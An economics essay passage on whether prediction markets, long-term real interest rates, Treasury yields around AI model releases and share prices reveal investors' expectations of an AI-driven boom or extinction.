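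Prediction markets can be hard to settle even after the event. More than $6 million had gone into Polymarket-style contracts on the Venezuelan presidential election, whose rules pointed both to official information, according to which Maduro had won, and to credible reporting, according to which he hadn't. a16z crypto's *When prediction markets fail* describes this case and a market with over $200 million in bets on whether President Zelensky would wear a suit. That market first settled as Yes, after several news outlets had called his outfit a suit, then flipped to No when holders of a digital token disputed the result. On Polymarket, someone proposes an outcome, others have two hours to challenge it, and a vote of token holders can decide disputed cases. A single ambiguous word can also make an outcome unclear. Traders put about $57 million on whether the rapper Cardi B would "perform"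 at the 2026 Super Bowl, where she appeared briefly in the background without a microphone.

Once traders expect a dispute, the price includes their guess about the ruling. Suppose they give a clear announcement of AGI a 6% chance and an ambiguous remark a 12% chance, and think an ambiguous remark would count half the time. The price should then be

6% + 0.5 × 12% = 12%

which is what Polymarket showed in June, but only half of it comes from the event that most readers have in mind.

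Even a perfect price on the announcement would forecast only its timing, and few traders seem interested in that. The AGI contract for 2025 attracted less than a hundredth of the money bet on Cardi B.

### Prices that depend on a policy

Governments would find markets more useful if prices could show what a policy would do. Futarchy, Hanson's proposed system of government in which voters would choose the goals and markets would choose the policies, relies on this. In a typical design, the exchange opens two markets on the same outcome, one for if the government adopts the policy and one for if it doesn't. Once the government decides, the exchange cancels all trades in the market for the option it didn't choose and returns the stakes. The two prices should therefore show the chance of the outcome with and without the policy.

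Even when these prices are accurate, relying on them can lead to a very bad decision. Suppose a pause in AI development would halve the risk of a catastrophe that leaves traders alive to collect their winnings. The danger is equally likely to be high or low, and nobody yet knows which. The government will learn more before it decides, and it will probably order a pause only if the danger looks high.

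| | Risk without a pause | Risk with a pause | Chance that the government pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger is high | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| Danger is low | 2% | 1% | 10% |

If the government pauses, the danger is probably high, and the chance of a catastrophe is

0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 1% = 18.1%

If it doesn't pause, the danger is probably low, and the chance is

0.1 × 40% + 0.9 × 2% = 5.8%

The market would show 18 cents with a pause and 6 cents without one. A minister who compared these prices would conclude that a pause triples the risk, when it actually halves it. The prices are misleading because traders correctly infer that a government that pauses must have seen something alarming. More traders, more money and higher interest would only bring the prices closer to these figures.

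The problem goes away if the decision reveals nothing about the danger. The government could publish everything it knows and let people trade until the moment it decides. That helps, but officials would have to keep no secrets about the most sensitive technology they deal with, and traders would have to believe that they had none. The government could also decide by lottery. In the example, a coin toss would give the correct comparison, with prices of 10.5 cents with a pause and 21 cents without one.

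A government that doesn't want to choose its AI policy entirely at random could announce a 5% chance of choosing by lottery and cancel every trade if it decides in the normal way. Prices would then show the policy's effect, but 19 times out of 20 traders would only get their stakes back. Research that could earn $100,000 in an ordinary market would therefore earn $5,000 on average. If the bets are on a catastrophe that might take ten years to happen, the winners might also have to wait that long to be paid.

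## Interest rates as a forecast

The interest that traders could earn elsewhere distorts prices in long prediction markets, but interest rates may also contain a forecast. Investors trade 30-year US government bonds in far larger amounts than anyone has bet on AGI. Buyers must decide what a dollar in the 2050s is worth to them now, which should depend on whether they expect to be alive then and how rich they expect to be.

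Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, proposed using long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation) to forecast when superhuman AI will arrive. People have little reason to save if they expect to be very rich or dead soon. If enough investors expected either, borrowers would have to offer higher rates to attract savings, so long-term real rates would rise years before the AI existed.

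### Why good and bad expectations both raise the rate

Consider someone who could spend a dollar today or lend it for a year. Three things make the repayment worth less to her than the dollar. She is impatient, which costs p a year. There is a chance d that humanity will be extinct by then. And if her consumption grows by g, an extra dollar will matter less to her. If each 1% of extra consumption lowers the value of a dollar by c%, she loses another g × c. She will lend only if the interest makes up for all three, so the real rate is

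r = p + d + g × c

Adding the terms gives the exact rate if everything compounds continuously. Suppose p is 1%, d is zero and c is 1. A c of 1 means a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. Growth of 2% a year gives a rate of 3%. Growth of 30%, the benchmark that Chow and colleagues use for transformative AI, gives 31%. An extinction hazard of 3% a year adds three percentage points to either rate.

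A rate of 6% could therefore mean that investors expect 5% growth and no danger, or 2% growth and a 3% yearly risk of extinction, which amounts to a 60% chance within 30 years. Because the rate alone can't distinguish between these cases, a high rate can at best forecast when something enormous will happen.

The effect of an expected loss of control is even harder to determine. The rate would rise, as it does for prosperity, if people expected to live comfortably under machine rule, but it would fall if they expected to survive in poverty, because they would value savings more. Uncertainty also lowers the rate, because people save as a precaution. In the simplest version, the reduction is half of c² times the variance of growth, which comes to eight percentage points when c is 2 and the standard deviation of growth is 20 percentage points.

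### How much a modest probability would show

The 31% figure is based on the assumption that everyone is sure of the boom. Real investors would give the boom a probability, and long-term rates respond surprisingly little to probabilities well below 100%.

Suppose the rate would be 3% in an ordinary world, and a boom with 30% growth might begin in 20 years. A 30-year bond would then pay out ten years into the boom, when people would be so rich that the money would be worth very little to them. A 50% chance of the boom therefore roughly halves what people will pay for the bond today. Halving the price adds only about two points a year to the rate over 30 years, and the same chance of extinction would have nearly the same effect.

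| Chance of the event | 30-year rate, boom from year 20 | 30-year rate, extinction within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.3% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 5.1% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.2% | 10.7% |

A low interest rate is good evidence that investors don't consider either outcome nearly certain, but it is weak evidence against a 10% chance. Most published estimates of extinction risk would raise rates too little to notice. For example, AI experts gave a 3% chance of extinction by AI before 2100, which would add about 0.04 percentage points to the interest rate if the risk were spread evenly over the period.

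### Growth, danger and saving in past data

Chow and colleagues checked whether real rates rise with expected growth, using professional forecasts from 89 countries. For countries that issue inflation-linked bonds, they used the yield on those bonds, which is already a real rate because the payments rise with prices. For other countries, they subtracted forecast inflation from the yield on ordinary bonds. They adjusted both measures for the risk that a government would default.

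When expected growth rose by one percentage point, real rates rose by between 0.2 and 1 point, with an average of 0.53. If 0.53 is the right value of c, an expected jump from 2% to 30% growth would add about 15 points to real rates instead of 28. A rise that large would still be hard to miss if investors were sure the growth was coming. But nobody in the surveys expected anything close to 30% growth, so applying the estimate to transformative AI extrapolates as far beyond the data as any of the growth curves do. Changes in expected growth also explained at most 10% of the changes in real rates.

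High real rates also tended to come before high growth in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. This supports the idea that bond investors can anticipate growth some way ahead, but the record is short. The American data begin in 1999, so they include only one non-overlapping 20-year period.

Most of the evidence on how people respond to danger comes from risks to individuals. When a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy in parts of Malawi, people there saved more and spent more on education. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to around 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the assumption that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but investors who read about AI risk may react much less than someone with a specific diagnosis. For dangers that everyone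 shares, Chow and colleagues cite a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, which found that people saved less where fear of nuclear war was greater. This is weak evidence because the countries differ in many other ways.

### Rates since 2020

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on 31 March 2026, Halperin put the American 30-year real interest rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the normal historical range. He concluded that markets were not confidently predicting 30% growth within a few decades. He also said that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect from the interest rate, although such growth would itself be astounding.

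We can infer a probability from the 2.75% rate, since a bond loses nearly all its value to investors in either a boom or an extinction. The result depends almost entirely on what the rate would otherwise be, which nobody can observe. Someone who thinks it would be 2.5% should infer about a 7% chance of a boom or an extinction within 30 years. Someone who thinks it would be 2% should infer a 20% chance, and someone who thinks it would be 1.5% should infer 31%.

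Economists can't estimate that rate very precisely, because so many forces act on it. Ageing populations and slower productivity growth pushed real rates down for decades. Growing government debt and AI companies' borrowing to build data centres probably push them up. Officials at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, disagree even about whether AI will raise or lower rates. One governor, Michael Barr, raised his estimate of the long-run real rate partly because of higher productivity, while the chair, Kevin Warsh, thinks AI will hold down inflation and so allow lower rates.

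Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, looked for the cause of the recent rise in the natural rate, the short-term real interest rate that would remain once temporary disturbances had faded. By many estimates, it has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If AI had led investors to raise their estimates of the natural rate, the rate should have jumped when they learned something new about AI. Instead, it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over the three-day windows around major model releases. News about the government's budget accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and the central bank's meetings accounted for none of it.

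They call the rise a puzzle, though they acknowledge that they may have chosen the wrong dates or measured the natural rate badly. An unexplained percentage point that lasted for 30 years would have the same effect on a bond's price as a 26% chance of extinction.

### Bond yields around AI releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) had already reported the fall in yields around model releases. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and Andrews and Farboodi extended it in July 2026 to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by around a tenth of a percentage point on average, starting shortly before the release, and stayed lower for weeks.

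Andrews and Farboodi tested whether this could be chance by drawing random dates from the same years 5,000 times and measuring how yields moved around them. After correcting for having tested many bonds, they found that chance would produce a result this strong about 4% of the time for windows of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13% for windows of 30. This is moderately good evidence. Dropping any single release date makes little difference, but dropping certain combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

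They then split the releases according to whether forecasters on Metaculus had moved their expected date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, but not around the other 13. Investors thus seem to have responded to faster AI progress, but Chow and colleagues would predict that yields rise if investors increasingly expect a boom or extinction.

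The formula allows two main explanations for a fall in interest rates. Investors may have lowered their forecasts of annual consumption growth, by about 0.05 percentage points per release if c is 2. Or they may have come to think extinction, or a world so rich that money stops mattering, was less likely. In that case, their estimate of the yearly chance of such an extreme outcome fell by about 0.1 percentage points per release, or 2.9 points over all 30. The second explanation is hard to believe, because investors would have had to put that chance at 2.9% or more when ChatGPT appeared.

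Andrews and Farboodi tested the second reading by comparing ordinary government bonds with inflation-protected ones that pay out on the same date. Both would be worthless after extinction, so the chance of extinction cancels out of the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, that ratio moved in the direction of lower expected inflation for bonds of about nine years or more, although the statistical evidence was only marginal for many of them. If the ratio really moved, changing fears of extinction can't be the whole explanation.

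Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell after releases of closed models, which the company keeps control of, and rose after releases of open models, which anyone can download. All of the main releases in Andrews and Farboodi's study were closed, so the effect of AI news as a whole may be smaller than their results suggest.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Kung, Lustig and Paron offer a more optimistic explanation. Faster growth would raise tax revenue and make American government debt safer, and investors accept lower yields on safer debt. If this is right, the price of insurance against an American default should have fallen too, but Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price.

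### Why the rate might not respond

Perhaps few people with money expect transformative AI. Wealthier investors have more influence on prices, so the beliefs of a few thousand researchers would hardly move the market for government bonds. Chow and colleagues reply that ordinary savers needn't foresee anything as long as financial markets do. Some companies are also acting on high expectations. Halperin mentions a Meta bond of about $27 billion, and thinks that borrowing for data centres is probably raising rates already. However, a company can build a data centre because it expects good profits, without expecting economic growth of 30% a year.

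A believer could try to profit from the market's mistake by selling long-term bonds short, which means selling borrowed bonds and buying them back later. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 5% within a year, a bond that makes a single payment at the end would fall about 45% in price, and the believer would collect most of the difference. But she profits only if other investors come to agree with her while she can still use the money. If they don't notice the danger until the last few weeks, she will have paid the costs of the trade for years and gained almost nothing. If they notice a boom that late, her winnings will arrive just as everyone is becoming rich. She could instead borrow and spend, as in the private bets on doom, but lenders limit how much she can borrow. Investors therefore have the least reason to correct the market if its mistake is to underestimate the chance of a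 sudden end.

The argument also assumes that the people who buy safe bonds will share in the growth. Suppose owners of AI companies expect their consumption to grow by 30% a year, while workers expect theirs to fall by 2%. With p at 1% and c at 1, the owners would lend only at 31% or more, but the workers would accept −1%. If the owners can borrow only a limited amount against their future wealth, the workers will buy the bonds and the rate could be negative during a boom.

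Maresca has modelled AI's effect on interest rates twice, with opposite results. In Maresca (2025), people save to secure a larger share of AI's gains, yet interest rates rise well before any breakthrough. His later abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a model in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero. The second result would fit the falling yields around AI releases. So would a model in which the gains go to wealthy households, who save more of what they get and need somewhere safe to put it. Chow and colleagues had argued in 2023 that, other things being equal, higher growth still raises rates in standard models with unequal incomes. Maresca's second model differs because AI also changes who receives the income. Inequality does much less to weaken the argument that expecting extinction raises rates,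 since savings would be useless if nobody survived.

Even widely shared growth might not make an extra dollar less valuable. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that this depends on what the growth produces. People would soon have enough of today's goods, but if growth brought treatments that added decades of healthy life, a rich person in 2050 might want money as badly as a poorer person does today. People would then have good reason to save for 2050. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could break the link between growth and interest rates.

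Finally, bond investors may be wrong. In the blog post that preceded their paper, Chow and colleagues argued that either low long-term rates show that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating it. They take the first possibility seriously because many people with large sums at stake compete to find mistakes in prices. That competition works best when mistakes come to light quickly. A hedge fund that misjudges next month's inflation loses money next month, but nobody has yet won or lost a 30-year bet on superhuman AI. The professional forecasters who underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress also had strong records, so bond traders could have made the same error.

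### Share prices

Share prices may not distinguish extinction from prosperity any better than interest rates do. Extinction makes every company worthless and prosperity should make many of them richer, but prosperity also raises interest rates, and investors value a company's future profits less when rates are high.

If dividends grow as fast as the economy forever, a share is worth its yearly dividend divided by r − g. Replacing r with the formula for the interest rate gives

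price / dividend = 1 / (p + d + (c − 1) × g)

The table shows the result with p at 1%.

| Investors expect | Price in years of dividends, c = 1 | Price in years of dividends, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 100 | 33 |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 100 | 3 |
| 2% growth, 3% yearly extinction risk | 25 | 17 |

When c is 1, faster growth in dividends and a higher interest rate cancel exactly. A boom raises share prices only when c is below 1. When c is 2, a boom lowers them more than the danger of extinction does. Researchers who study asset prices usually assume a value below 1, while macroeconomists often assume one above 1. Permanent growth of 30% is an extreme assumption, but a shorter boom would move prices in the same directions.

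Share prices can still help explain a rise in interest rates in one case. If both rose sharply, fear of extinction would be a poor explanation, because it lowers share prices. If rates rose and share prices fell, investors might be expecting either extinction or a boom.

The share prices of individual companies are no easier to interpret. Chow and colleagues point out that the company that builds transformative AI may not be publicly traded, may have promised to give away its largest profits, or may have them taken by a government. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, a 2023 paper, suggests comparing groups of companies instead, because firms that own AI or supply what it needs should become more valuable, and firms that AI can replace should become less valuable. This comparison is a better test of whether investors expect AI to transform the economy. But extinction would wipe out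 both groups, so its probability cancels out, as it does when comparing the two kinds of government bond.

A high price for AI shares could reflect worry. A worker who fears that AI will take her job might buy them as insurance, since they would pay off when she lost her wages. In any case, Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, nor the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia moved consistently around the 30 release dates.
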